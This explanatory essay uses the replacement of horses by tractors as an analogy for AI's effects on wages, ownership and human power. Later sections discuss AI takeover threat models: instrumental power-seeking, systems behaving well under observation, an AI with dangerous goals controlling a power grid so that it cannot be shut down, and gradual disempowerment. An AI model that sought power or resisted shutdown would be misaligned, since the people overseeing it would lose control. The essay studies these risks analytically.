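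*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) shows that, in an economic model, more AI lowers both wages and the return on AI when AI is a perfect substitute for labour, but raises wages when AI complements labour.

But imperfect substitution is not enough to save a worker, as the farm example shows. One tractor does the work of five horses at ploughing and ten at haulage, so the two are imperfect substitutes by Tabarrok's definition. The tractor even makes the horse more productive, since the horse adds 10 ton-miles of haulage by ploughing beside a tractor and only 5 on its own. At 2 cents a ton-mile, that still doesn't cover the cost of its feed. Tabarrok allows for this when he says that prices may fall by more than productivity rises.

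His history is also too simple. He describes engines as "pretty much just 100x better than horses at all of their tasks", but early tractors could not do many of a horse's jobs. Engines became close substitutes for horses because engineers spent decades making them able to do those jobs. Workers' prospects depend on whether AI will remain unable to do some jobs, and whether enough customers will pay people to do them.

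Many exceptions remained in late 2026. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on regular staff tasks at the research group Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards used for human employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including two newer ones, and none met the employee standard. On this evidence, AI resembles the tractor of the 1910s, which was very good at some jobs, while farmers still needed horses for the rest.

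Tabarrok's best example of a lasting difference is Moravec's paradox, the observation that arithmetic is easy for computers but moving around in the physical world is hard. He says the argument would weaken if robots improved greatly while AI's "raw intelligence" stagnated, because the relative gap between people and machines would close. AI models can now control robots in some simple physical tasks, so the gap supports his argument less securely than it seemed to in early 2025. The Epoch tests cover office work and don't measure how quickly the gap is closing.

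For now, the difference may protect some workers at the expense of others. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an extreme case in which US output is 32 per cent higher by 2030. Wages for cognitive work are then 11.5 per cent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other occupations grow faster than they otherwise would. The scenario is not a forecast, but it fits Tabarrok's claim that abundant AI can raise the value of work it cannot do. Capable robots would remove much of that benefit.

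### Whether people can keep up by using better tools

Farmers still earn a living even though food has become very cheap, because machines let each of them grow far more. Tabarrok points out that horses could not benefit in the same way because they cannot drive tractors. He expects AI to bring inventions that make people more productive, and he expects investors to supply the equipment. As evidence, he notes that wages rose over the past few centuries even though every worker faced growing competition from other humans, who are much closer substitutes for workers than AI is.

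Horses did use capital, however, including canals and the horse-drawn machinery that transformed nineteenth-century farming. New investment later shifted to tractors and their equipment. Olmstead and Rhode describe equipment makers building larger, more durable implements suited to tractors. By 1939 the tractor industry employed more wage-earners than the rest of the farm equipment industry combined. Horses fell behind partly because engineers and investors had stopped improving horse-drawn equipment.

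In the discussion under *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, its author sketches a small model of the same process for people. Output comes from two sources:

Y = A_h·L^α·K_h^(1−α) + A_r·K_r

The first term is the output of people working with equipment, and the second is the output of machines working alone. *L* is the number of workers, *K_h* is the capital that helps them and *K_r* is the capital used for full automation. *A_h* and *A_r* measure how good each technology is, and α is labour's share of the output that people help make.

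Investors put capital wherever it earns most, so when both kinds are in use they must earn the same return:

(1−α)·A_h·(L/K_h)^α = A_r

Rearranging gives the equipment per worker:

K_h/L = ((1−α)·A_h/A_r)^(1/α)

As *A_r* rises relative to *A_h*, investors move capital away from workers. The wage is what one more worker adds, α·A_h·(K_h/L)^(1−α). Substituting the equipment per worker shows that the wage is proportional to

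A_h^(1/α)·A_r^(−(1−α)/α)

If *A_h* grows at rate g_h and *A_r* at rate g_r, the wage therefore grows at approximately

(g_h − (1−α)·g_r)/α

It holds steady when g_h = (1−α)·g_r. If α is two-thirds, a common estimate, the tools that help people must improve at least a third as fast as full automation to keep it from falling.

| Human-assisting technology (g_h) | Full automation (g_r) | Wage growth per year |
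|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | +1% |
| 2% | 6% | 0 |
| 2% | 10% | −2% |
| 2% | 20% | −7% |
| 4% | 10% | +1% |

If the technology people work with improves by 2 per cent a year and automation improves by 10 per cent, wages fall by about 2 per cent a year and halve in about 35 years. They fall because equipment per worker shrinks by about 12 per cent a year. If wages started at ten times the cost of a worker's upkeep, they would take about 115 years to fall to that cost, or about 33 years if automation improved by 20 per cent a year.

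This partly supports Tabarrok. Tools for people do not have to improve as fast as automation, so a moderate acceleration could keep wages rising. But his general claim that capital accumulation will raise wages holds only while capital is scarce and all of it goes to equipping workers. Once investors find it worth building machines that work alone, any extra capital goes into those machines, and the total amount of capital no longer appears in the wage formula. Wages then depend on how fast tools for people improve relative to automation.

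The model has only one product, so it cannot include a preference for things made by people. All workers in it are alike, and capital moves instantly, whereas real factories and offices take years to replace. It also leaves out land and energy, which excludes Barnett's long-run worry and any rise in upkeep. The two growth rates are assumed, although AI could speed up both. The technology that helps people could also get worse. One reader noted that horses became less useful as towns rebuilt their roads for cars, and that someone whose job is mostly talking to colleagues may become less productive once most of those colleagues are AI systems.

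Automation may not yet have reached the point where it lowers average wages. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) shows that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labour share that maximises wages depends only on capital per worker. It estimates that the current labour share is above that level, so further automation would raise average wages while shrinking labour's share of income. Some sectors could still lose, and inequality would grow. This result is about the next stage of automation, so it could hold even if Barnett is right about what happens after machines can do everything.

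### Whether the owners will buy what people make

Tabarrok also argues that the humans who own AI, and everyone who buys its cheap products, will have more to spend. When machines make some goods almost free, people tend to spend what they save on things that are still expensive, which usually need human labour. He observes that Google made research far cheaper, and that people spend the gains on healthcare and restaurant tips. He also expects demand for handmade luxuries to last and laws to limit AI in some industries. The money saved by mechanised farming, by contrast, mostly went to goods and services that horses could not provide.

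*What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, gives the "relational sector", work valued partly because a person does it, as the first candidate for what will stay scarce. This is probably the strongest of the three defences against Barnett's argument, because no AI, however capable, is a perfect substitute if customers want a human teacher or priest.

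Horses had a small relational sector too, because racing and pony rides require an actual horse. According to Olmstead and Rhode, the United States had about 5.3 million horses, mules and other equines on 1 January 1999, nearly all of them for recreation. That demand kept horses in comfortable work, but the total was only about a fifth of the number of horses and mules on farms at the 1918 peak, even though the country had far more people to ride them.

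Unlike horses, people can provide a wide range of services and buy them from one another. A teacher can spend her wages on a musician, who can spend his on a nurse. But all three also need food, housing and energy from producers who may no longer want their labour, and they can pay for these only if money comes in from people who own something those producers do want. Demand for human services is therefore more likely to protect workers if ownership is broad. A small group could have enormous incomes and still want only a limited number of human tutors and cooks. Tabarrok also considers whether AI might invent new status goods that people cannot make, perhaps in virtual worlds, and whether these might take most spending.

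Low wages would not have to mean poverty. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work as soon as possible, published the essay *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), which argues that wages may collapse while most people become much richer. People would live on investments and government transfers, as many retired people do now. The essay points out that wealth from mechanisation allowed families to stop sending children to work, and that social spending in rich countries has grown from less than a tenth of national income in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 per cent. Throughout that period, though, governments and employers still needed most adults to work, and premise 1 implies that the transfers would be less secure if that need disappeared.

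## Who the horses, the cars and the owners stand for

Three parties were involved when machines replaced horses: the horses that lost their work, the machines that took it over, and the people who owned both. The owners held power throughout, as the farmer did when he replaced his horses with a tractor, so cars never took power from horses. People who compare AI with cars usually make clear who the horses are but leave the owners vague, although the owners decided what happened to the horses.

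Writers have cast the parts in three ways, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Horses | Machines | Owners | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | AI | A small group of people | Concentration of power: the group decides what everyone else gets |
| All people | Whatever AI finds more useful than people | AI | Loss of human control: AI decides what to keep |
| Jobs | AI and robots | People in general | Paid work shrinks, and people live on what the machines produce |

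### A small group as the owners

The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) opens *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* with a television cartoon about a superintelligent yogurt. The yogurt advises the US government in exchange for a lease on Ohio, and later for supreme power over the country. Carvalho finds it more illuminating to see the yogurt as the economic and political elite that AI could create than as AI itself, which is how he expects most viewers to see it. He describes the pressing problem as "not AI vs Humans, but rather Humans vs Humans".

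In this version of the analogy, AI does what its owners want, as a tractor does, so other people's fate depends on what the owners want. Carvalho thinks an elite served by machines would have little reason to support a basic income and some reason to undo reforms such as public education. At the extreme, it might see no reason for the rest of the population to exist. He presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

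He also mentions a human parallel, the samurai of nineteenth-century Japan, whose swordsmanship was no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles. Unlike horses, the samurai had a privileged position, and they lost it when their skill stopped mattering. The episode supports the idea that power depends on usefulness, but it also shows that a new weapon can make more people useful, as the rifle did for peasants.

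The horse analogy is inexact because a farmer owned both his horses and his tractor, whereas the owners of AI don't own other people. They can stop hiring people, but they would also need control over land, food, the police or the state to decide how those people live.

### Jobs as the horses

In the most hopeful version of the analogy, the horses stand for human labour, not human beings. RethinkX's *What do you mean by this time we are the horses?* (2026) says the analogy is about a factor of production losing to something cheaper and better. It argues that horses had no say or stake in what happened to them, whereas people design, build and own the new technology and can choose how to share its benefits. It doesn't expect retraining to save jobs, because general-purpose machines could do the new tasks too, so it recommends protecting people rather than jobs.

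RethinkX expects this to happen about as fast as horses were displaced, which it says took roughly fifteen years. That figure is about right for American towns but much too short for farms.

If the horses stand for jobs, the same person can lose a wage as a worker and gain a dividend as a shareholder. The effect can also differ between occupations. The journalist Annie Lowrey, writing in The Atlantic, told readers to ask whether they were coal or a horse. The economist DeLong (2026) takes up her question in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*. Steam engines became about forty times as efficient between 1750 and 1900. Each ton of coal did more work, so people found more uses for it and burned far more of it. DeLong expects occupations that can use AI as a tool, such as software engineering, to resemble coal for a while. Over longer periods, he thinks any set of tasks could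 be replaced as horses were, and coal itself eventually gave way to oil.

DeLong adds that the steam engine made coal barons rich and horse breeders poor. He blames the wrong engine for the breeders' losses, because steam replaced the horses that turned mills but not horses in general.

This casting is weakest where it treats "people" in general as the owners, because wealth is very unevenly held. Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2015), in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, cite an estimate that the richest 1 per cent held 48 per cent of the world's wealth in 2014. They also quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of every known society has owned almost nothing, generally little more than 5 per cent of the total. If ownership of AI is similarly uneven, many people will lose their wages and receive little or nothing in dividends. The blogger Horn (2017), in *Are humans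 like horses?*, objects that the metaphor hides this inequality. He writes that workers, unlike horses, invented the machines that now threaten them, while a small class of owners collects the gains.

The hopeful casting and the small-group casting can therefore describe the same technology with different owners. A society could move from one to the other without any change in what the machines can do.

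### All people as the horses

Lowenstein has made the fullest case for treating AI as the owner in the analogy. He is a historian of the modern Chinese economy at Stanford's Hoover Institution. He turned to horses after he read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and people who worked on AI did not reassure him. He made the argument in a working paper and explained it in an interview with the institution's history group.

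Lowenstein starts with the partnership between people and horses, which lasted almost 6,000 years. For the first three or four thousand, people used horses mostly for war and to some extent for transport, while oxen did most of the heavy farm work. Between about AD 1000 and the Industrial Revolution, horses became farmers' essential draft animals, and then industry used them as well. Throughout, growing human capability and wealth increased the demand for horses. Lowenstein thinks the people who predicted the horse's end too early were right that technology could replace it but underestimated how hard that would be.

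By about 1920, in his account, machines could do almost anything a horse could do, and do it better, so further economic growth no longer raised demand for horses. People liked horses and still do, but not enough to set aside huge areas of land for horse feed forever.

Lowenstein expects a very capable AI to face the same choice about people. If it has goals of its own and isn't specifically trying to promote human welfare, it will have strong economic reasons to use the resources that people need, even if it doesn't dislike anyone. He argues that neither trade nor competition among AI systems is likely to prevent this, and he recommends considering dramatically slowing or halting AI development.

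The history supports several parts of this. Competition among farmers did not help horses, because each farmer had the same reason to buy a tractor. Affection did little to keep up their numbers either, because it led farmers to keep their old horses but not to replace them.

The horse's decline can suggest how an indifferent owner might treat people, but it gives no reason to expect AI to become the owner. People had controlled horses for thousands of years before they stopped needing them. Today people own AI systems, and AI has no comparable control over farmland or power stations. The horse's decline also doesn't show what AI would want. People had their own needs long before they tamed horses, while developers try to shape an AI's goals through training. Lowenstein's conclusion depends on developers failing to make AI care enough about people, and that claim about alignment needs a separate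 argument.

### Why the two-stage argument needs two castings

In the argument that power passes to an elite and then from the elite to AI, the elite start as owners and become horses, while AI starts as a car and becomes the owner. Nothing in the history of farming resembles this. Even if the horses' decline made each stage plausible by itself, it would not help explain how the first leads to the second.

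Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described advanced AI as "a country of geniuses in a data center". *All Watched Over* (2026) asks whether the company that owns the data centre or the AI itself would rule that country, and gives reasons to worry about both. More capable AI has needed ever more computing power, data and energy, so perhaps only a few organisations will be able to afford it, and they may capture all the value it creates. They and others may also be tempted to give AI more control in return for economic or military advantages, which could shift power from a small group to the AI itself. Farmers never faced that temptation with tractors, because a tractor could not run a farm.

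*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a fictional scenario in which the change is half complete. In 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons and soon outperform humans at nearly everything. Only a tiny fraction of humans still matter to the economy, as owners of robots in places where the law still lets people own machines more intelligent than themselves. Humans also become a minority of voters, so the remaining owners depend on a law that a mostly robot electorate could repeal. The scenario is not evidence that any of this will happen, but it shows that the machines would need legal or practical powers that no car or tractor ever had.

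*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* uses a different historical comparison that might fill the gap, the landed aristocracy. Aristocrats were owners and lost their dominance, though they lost it to other people.

The remedies that would help also depend on who the horses, the cars and the owners stand for. A law that spread ownership of AI companies among all citizens would help if the danger were losing power to a small group, but not much if the AI stopped obeying its owners.

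### What people have that horses lacked

Brynjolfsson and McAfee, both then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accept that human labour might one day lose its importance the way horse labour did. But they argue that people, unlike horses, can choose to prevent themselves from becoming economically irrelevant.

One reason is that people own property. Individuals own all the private wealth in capitalist societies, directly or through institutions such as pension funds, so they could redistribute it to replace lost wages. Brynjolfsson and McAfee suggest a "robot dividend" modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents a share each year ($1,884 in 2014). People can also vote, unlike horses. Alaskans approved the constitutional amendment that created the fund by about two to one. Voters already influence minimum wages and decide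 whether companies such as Uber may operate, and they could restrict technologies that destroy jobs. If voting failed, people could revolt, whereas Brynjolfsson and McAfee note that horses, as far as we can tell, accepted their irrelevance without protest.

In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) later gave a reason to doubt how secure this is. He accepts that a fully automated economy could share its output widely, but says the people receiving those shares would have little bargaining power if someone decided to take the shares away. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, raised a similar worry with 80,000 Hours, based on history. He thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the best recipe for growth. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. If he is right, people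 have votes and property partly because they are useful, and they cannot count on either as a separate defence once they stop being useful.

Alaska is some evidence against this view, because residents receive the dividend whether or not they work. But they live in a country that still needs workers and taxpayers, so the fund can't show whether such a payment would survive in one that didn't.

People could also keep their votes and still lose influence. In the robot scenario above, humans can still vote but become politically weak because robots outnumber them at the polls. A constitution that guaranteed every adult a vote would not prevent this unless it also specified who else could vote.

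Revolt has similar limits. Strikes work by withholding labour that somebody wants. An uprising can succeed without strikes, but it has to overcome or win over the people who would otherwise put it down, and machines might replace many of them. Duvenaud points to North Korea, where he thinks people would have changed their form of government long ago if they had had almost any say in it. He also doubts that governments would let citizens use AI that was really good at organising protests against them. Ordinary people might get a restricted version while the state kept the full one. All of these means of resistance probably work best while employers and armies still need people, so it matters a great deal whether people see the change coming.

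Unlike horses, people can try to foresee what is coming, but they sometimes get it wrong, as the USDA did when it warned of a shortage of work animals. Even a correct forecast might not be enough. Duvenaud gives the example of the First World War, which people could see coming, but their efforts to prevent it helped to bring it about. He argues that even with good advice, including advice from AI, it is still hard to get everyone to act on it together.

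People also build AI, whereas horses had no influence on the design of the tractor. In principle, people could build a different kind of AI. Brynjolfsson distinguishes AI that automates what people already do from AI that augments people by letting them do things they could not do before. Augmentation keeps people indispensable and so preserves their bargaining power. He thinks technologists, business executives and policy-makers all have too much incentive to automate instead. Most people may therefore have no real say in what AI is for, even though it is people who build it.

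Brynjolfsson also argues that by putting what they know into AI, people could give up a source of power that horses never had. Whoever bought a horse got all of its strength, but an employer cannot buy a worker's knowledge in the same way, because it stays in the worker's head, and no one person can hold enough of it to run even a medium-sized business. Companies have therefore had to share decisions and income with the people who have that knowledge. Once machines hold it, somebody can own it, sell it or collect it in one place.

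Finally, horses had no control to lose, which limits the comparison. A horse that went from hauling coal to grazing in a field lost its work and probably gained a better life. If people stopped working and lost their say over their own lives and over society in the process, they would be disempowered however comfortable they were.

### The horses that people kept

Horses did not die out, because people still keep them for recreation, and this makes some people more hopeful. The website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* responds in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* It says that most of the remaining horses are alive because people like them, so humans would have to hope that AI cared about humans in the same way. It adds that if the human population fell by over 80 per cent, as the horse population did, that would be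 the worst event in human history.

The page also describes a hypothetical in which people could buy artificial horses that were cheaper, more affectionate and more fun to ride. Presumably even fewer real horses would remain. Someone who keeps a horse for the pleasure of riding may accept a substitute, unless they care about that particular horse. Similarly, an AI that merely enjoyed human conversation might find something it enjoyed more. According to If Anyone Builds It, AI is unlikely to care about humans even slightly if developers race to build superintelligence. The horse analogy cannot support that claim, because it concerns how developers train AI.

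If the owners are a small group of humans, the leisure horses are a more hopeful precedent for whether people would survive and live well. Human rulers have relatives and friends among the people they rule, and most would probably care about them more than a farmer cared about horses. But being cared for does not give anyone power. The owner of a riding horse still decides whether it breeds, who may buy it and when a vet should put it down.

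Pessimists have a harder time explaining the Amish, Christian communities in North America, most of which still farm with horses and travel by buggy. In the discussion under *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, one commenter jokes that from a horse's perspective "the Amish are an aligned superintelligence". The Amish are far more capable than horses and could buy tractors, yet they have kept horses at work for generations after other farmers gave them up. Owners do not always switch to a cheaper machine, and competition does not always force them to.

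However, the Amish made the rules that benefit their horses for the sake of their own faith and communities, and the horses would lose if the Amish changed them. The owners are "aligned" only in the sense that what they want happens to suit the horses. The restraint of this small group also did very little for horses elsewhere, because other farmers went on mechanising.

Another comment puts the Amish themselves in the position of the horses. American society is much more powerful than they are and could easily manage without them, but it leaves them alone. The commenter hopes that a superintelligent AI would treat humanity the same way. This is a more attractive model than the riding horse, because the Amish own their land, can vote and largely run their own communities. They are disempowered in the sense that they have little influence over the direction of the country, but they have a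 great deal over their own lives.

The position of the Amish depends partly on laws about property and religion that other Americans also want. The Amish still sell food and furniture to their neighbours, too. An AI that had no use for human products and didn't need the same laws would need some other reason to leave people alone.

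## Gradual and sudden loss of human control

The Amish have very little influence over the direction of the United States, and most of them seem content with that. Whether other people could live like this beside AI depends partly on how they lost control. If AI systems seized control, people would keep only what the systems left them. If people lost control slowly, parliaments, courts and companies might continue in name, and people could live well for years before finding that they could no longer change the direction of their society.

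Premise 4 could come true through either gradual or sudden loss of human control. These depend on different claims about AI, so evidence for one is often not evidence for the other.

### How institutions could stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2025) gives the main account of gradual loss of control. It starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well only because none of them could thrive without people taking part. This extends premise 1 well beyond jobs.

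The conference version of the paper, *Position*, distinguishes two ways people control institutions. They do so explicitly when they vote or decide what to buy, and implicitly because institutions depend on them. For example, an employer who needs skilled staff benefits from good schools, whether or not anyone votes for better schooling. AI that does the work in people's place weakens both kinds of control.

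AI can displace people in the economy much as machines displaced horses. A company that replaces staff with cheaper AI gains on its rivals, so the rivals do the same. People lose wages and their role in decisions, because a manager who checks every choice an AI makes will be slower than a competitor who doesn't. As wages become a smaller share of income, producers have less reason to make what wage-earners want.

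The same argument applies to culture. Until recently, every song, sermon and news story was made by a person and needed other people to spread it, so ideas that badly harmed their believers tended to have too few people left to pass them on. AI systems can now write and recommend such works, and also act as companions. Ideas could therefore spread because they hold people's attention or serve a company's interests, even if they don't benefit their audience.

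A state funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its taxpayers productive and fairly content. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that citizens were represented. Officials could also use AI to influence what citizens believe, which would make it harder for citizens to organise. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique of the theory, Jedlička (2026) summarises the end state as an AI-run bureaucracy that works effectively but has no means of democratic participation.

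Kulveit and colleagues argue that people's influence weakens in all of these areas together, which makes it harder to use influence in one to make up for a loss in another. Ordinarily, people who lose their wages can vote for redistribution, and people whose government ignores them can protest and persuade. Suppose a government considers a heavy tax on automated work. By then, the companies that have automated most will have the most money for lobbying and advertising, and fewer workers will be left who could strike in favour of the tax. If the tax is rejected, automation continues, and its supporters will be weaker when they next propose it. A company or country that limits automation to keep people involved also risks losing out to others that don't.

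This pressure is weaker where one authority can bind all the competitors. A national law requiring a human judge in every court would put no domestic firm at a disadvantage. Such a law would do less about competition between countries, because they have no common government.

The theory describes a chain of plausible mechanisms but doesn't measure how far any of them has gone. It reached a wide audience in October 2026 through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest*, in which researchers, one of whom called it "a civilization-scale problem", argued that the time to prepare is now.

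### Losing influence without becoming poorer

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people's share of wealth and influence shrinks, though they may live better than ever. In the absolute case, they can no longer secure even their basic needs, even if the economy around them is extremely rich. Jedlička notes that the paper likens people in the absolute case to "cattle in an industrial farm". The comparison fits their powerlessness better than their economic role, because farmers keep cattle for what they produce, and the theory assumes that people no longer produce much.

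When people's share of total income shrinks, rising prices can leave them able to buy less of some things, even if their income grows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people at first receive all of an economy's income of 100 units. Later they receive 300 units out of 30,000, which is three times as much money but only 1 per cent of the total. If companies run by AI spend much of the other 99 per cent bidding for land, the price of land could more than triple, and people could afford less of it than before. They could still buy more of anything that machines could make in unlimited amounts.

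The aristocracy is a more comforting precedent, because many aristocrats lost rank without becoming worse off. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* uses it to show that owners can lose control of a society. In Britain, the Parliament Act of 1911 ended the House of Lords' power to veto money bills. A British duke today has far less power than his ancestor had in 1800, but he has antibiotics and central heating, and may well live in the same house. Many people would accept a similar decline for humanity.

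British aristocrats, however, lost power to people who also wanted secure property, clean water and good doctors, so they shared in what the new rulers built for themselves. They could also enter the professions and marry into business families. Russian nobles lost both rank and welfare after 1917. British nobles were protected by a legal order that the rising classes had their own reasons to keep, and an economy run by AI might not provide such reasons. Optimists can rightly answer that leaving the aristocrats alone took few resources because there were so few of them, and that a large enough AI economy could do the same for all humans with just as small a share of its resources. That would make generosity easier, but it wouldn't give anyone a motive to be generous.

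### What a takeover would require

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) presents a four-step argument for expecting a sudden loss of control. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI for many years.

1. AI progress will not stop at the human level, and systems as general as people will probably lead quickly to systems far better than people at science, business and war.
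2. Such systems will very likely act in pursuit of goals.
3. They will very likely have the wrong goals, because developers lack the understanding and methods to give them the right ones.
4. A system with the wrong goals and superior abilities would be lethal to people.

They conclude that if researchers build such systems with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction.

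An AI system could seek power without being hostile. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, explain that extra resources or continuing to run could help a system complete many different tasks, so it might seek them whatever its final goal. They add that this depends on the system and its constraints, and does not mean that every capable AI must seek power. The third step of the argument is therefore the hardest to establish. Developers can observe a system's behaviour, but good behaviour under observation is limited evidence of what it would do with much more power.

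In 2025, Bensinger and colleagues were uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and they would have been moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. If such a system arrived early and had the wrong goals, it could take over before gradual disempowerment had got very far.

Duvenaud is also pessimistic, but about gradual loss of control and over a longer period. In his 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in August 2025, he put the chance of "doom" (the destruction of much of what humanity values) by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. Such estimates are personal judgements, and even one person's can vary widely. Bensinger and colleagues quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton calling a 10 per cent chance of extinction within 20 years a reasonable number to give governments. They also quote him saying that he actually thought the existential risk was above 50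 per cent.

The two routes differ on five main points.

| | Gradual disempowerment | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Years or decades | Usually sudden, perhaps after hidden preparation |
| Intent to seize power | None needed | AI systems act to gain control |
| Coordination among AIs | None needed, since competition is enough | One dominant system, or several acting together |
| Misalignment required | Institutions drift away from human interests, even if each AI obeys its operator | AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human wishes |
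| Visible event to resist | Possibly none | A seizure of control, though people may notice it too late |

Duvenaud argues that people could gradually lose control of the future even if every AI faithfully followed its operator's goals. For example, one AI might write advertisements for a company, another might cut staff costs for a ministry, and a third might trade shares for a pension fund. Each may do exactly what its operator asks, but together they can still produce a society in which few people have any influence, even though none of the operators asked for that.

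### Whether people were ever in control

The economist Tyler Cowen called the gradual argument one of the smarter ones he had seen but was far from convinced, and asked on Marginal Revolution when humans were ever in control. The theory of Kulveit and colleagues requires only that institutions which depended on people could not drift too far from what people needed, even if people never steered history. It concerns the loss of that limit. A medieval king, for example, did not control his economy and his peasants controlled even less, but he could not fight for long if they all starved.

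Cowen mentions a related worry from the economist Robin Hanson, that no reliable competitive process keeps cultural evolution on a good path. If people have never controlled cultural change, they have little experience to draw on if AI speeds it up. Cowen's question could therefore be a reason for more concern as well as less.

Cowen also objects that the paper makes no real argument that a critical mass of AIs would collude against people. Chinese and American AIs seem unlikely to cooperate much, he says, and rich people don't collude much across borders either. He adds that one person has always had almost no bargaining power against a united society, yet societies hardly ever unite against anyone except extreme criminals. He doubts that only a few people will own AI, since people were already copying the Chinese model DeepSeek for very little money. He expects lasting checks and balances.

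This is a good argument against any takeover that needs many separate systems to act together. It is much weaker against gradual disempowerment, which can happen without collusion, as the replacement of horses did.

The case of the lone individual is harder to answer. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that he is safe because he shares laws and customs with millions of people whom others need. If nobody needed any of those people, the laws might change for all of them at once. However, societies already support many people who are too old or too ill to work, so usefulness can't be people's only protection. But most of these people have working relatives, and most workers expect to grow old. No society has yet had to decide what to do for a population it almost entirely didn't need.

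### Whether people would resist

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks gradual scenarios portray people as too passive. In his view, the theory includes feedback that reinforces the danger but none that slows it down. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and governments respond. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots of 1830 to 1834, in which farm workers broke threshing machines. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike, partly over AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation.

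Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has strong worker protections and stricter AI laws, the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures. For a loss of influence to be worldwide and permanent, all three systems would have to fail to prevent it.

He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations about AI become powerful enough to redirect its development, possibly before very advanced AI exists. The prediction that AI will make people powerless could defeat itself, because if enough people believe it, they may stop it from coming true. Beliefs also affect outcomes in a bank run, where customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

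Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and stop it. They answer "Not necessarily", because pressure on the economy spreads to politics and culture. This explains how resistance could fail, but Jedlička is right that they say little about how it would start, who would join it or when it might succeed.

His historical examples are less reassuring than he suggests, and he partly acknowledges this by saying that the riots' direct impact was often short-lived. Horses drove many of the threshing machines that the Swing rioters smashed, so the labourers were fighting a technology that gave horses more work. Machines took over threshing anyway. Resistance is very likely, but it has often delayed a change or improved its terms without reversing it.

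Some of the mechanisms on Jedlička's list could also speed up disempowerment. People whose incomes depend on AI companies might form a political bloc that defends the new order. People may also grow attached to AI. Jedlička describes an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded strongly within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for security while separated from their mothers. Children who grew up with such companions might be less willing to restrict them, although Jedlička thinks others would rebel against systems they found controlling. He also thinks a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades or permanently.

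Jedlička's critique makes a smooth decline in human influence seem less likely, but it doesn't show that people would keep their influence. He accepts that AI systems might attempt a takeover regardless of public debate, and that a gradual decline could continue for a long time before unrest or revolution suddenly broke out.

### How one route could turn into the other

People can lose influence gradually overall while single steps are still abrupt. Machines that improve steadily can suddenly match what they replace, as happened when tractors took over mowing, so slow technical progress doesn't guarantee a long warning. Bensinger and colleagues give the example of the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. An organisation that planned to rely on AI as soon as it outperformed the staff might go from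 using almost none to depending on it within a budget cycle or two.

Gradually becoming dependent on AI could also make a takeover easier. Suppose a country spends ten years handing its power grid, payment systems and much of its policing to AI, each time because the AI is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes. The engineers who could run the grid by hand retire, and nobody trains replacements. If a later version of the AI turns out to have dangerous goals, it already controls most of what it would need to seize, and the government can't shut it down without cutting off the country's electricity.

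A sudden crisis could also lead to a gradual loss of control. After a failed takeover or a huge cyberattack, a government might put AI in charge of its defences because human officers react too slowly, and then never find a safe moment to take the job back. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest that dependence may reduce the options for intervention, and that catastrophe may accelerate disempowerment.

They also show how to count the two dangers without leaving one out. Let *C* be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation in which AI plays a part. Let *E* be any of three permanent outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. Then

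P(E) = P(C)·(1 − Q) + P(E without C)

where *Q* is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes if the catastrophe happens. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophe is 20 per cent and *Q* is 75 per cent. The first term is then 5 per cent. If the chance of permanent disempowerment without any catastrophe is another 10 per cent, the total is 15 per cent, and a forecaster who considered only dramatic disasters would have missed two-thirds of it.

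The two terms don't overlap, but they can share causes. If people forgot how to run essential services without AI, both gradual disempowerment and permanent harm after a catastrophe would become more likely. That would raise the second term and lower *Q*.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz divides the dangers into two successive phases in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. In phase 1, people have to avoid a takeover. If they succeed, they enter phase 2, where they somehow have to keep effective control even though AI is better than them at essentially everything, by a growing margin. Success in phase 1 may make phase 2 harder in one way, because people have more reason to rely on AI they can trust. The phases could also overlap, since people may grow dependent on current systems before anyone knows whether later ones are safe.

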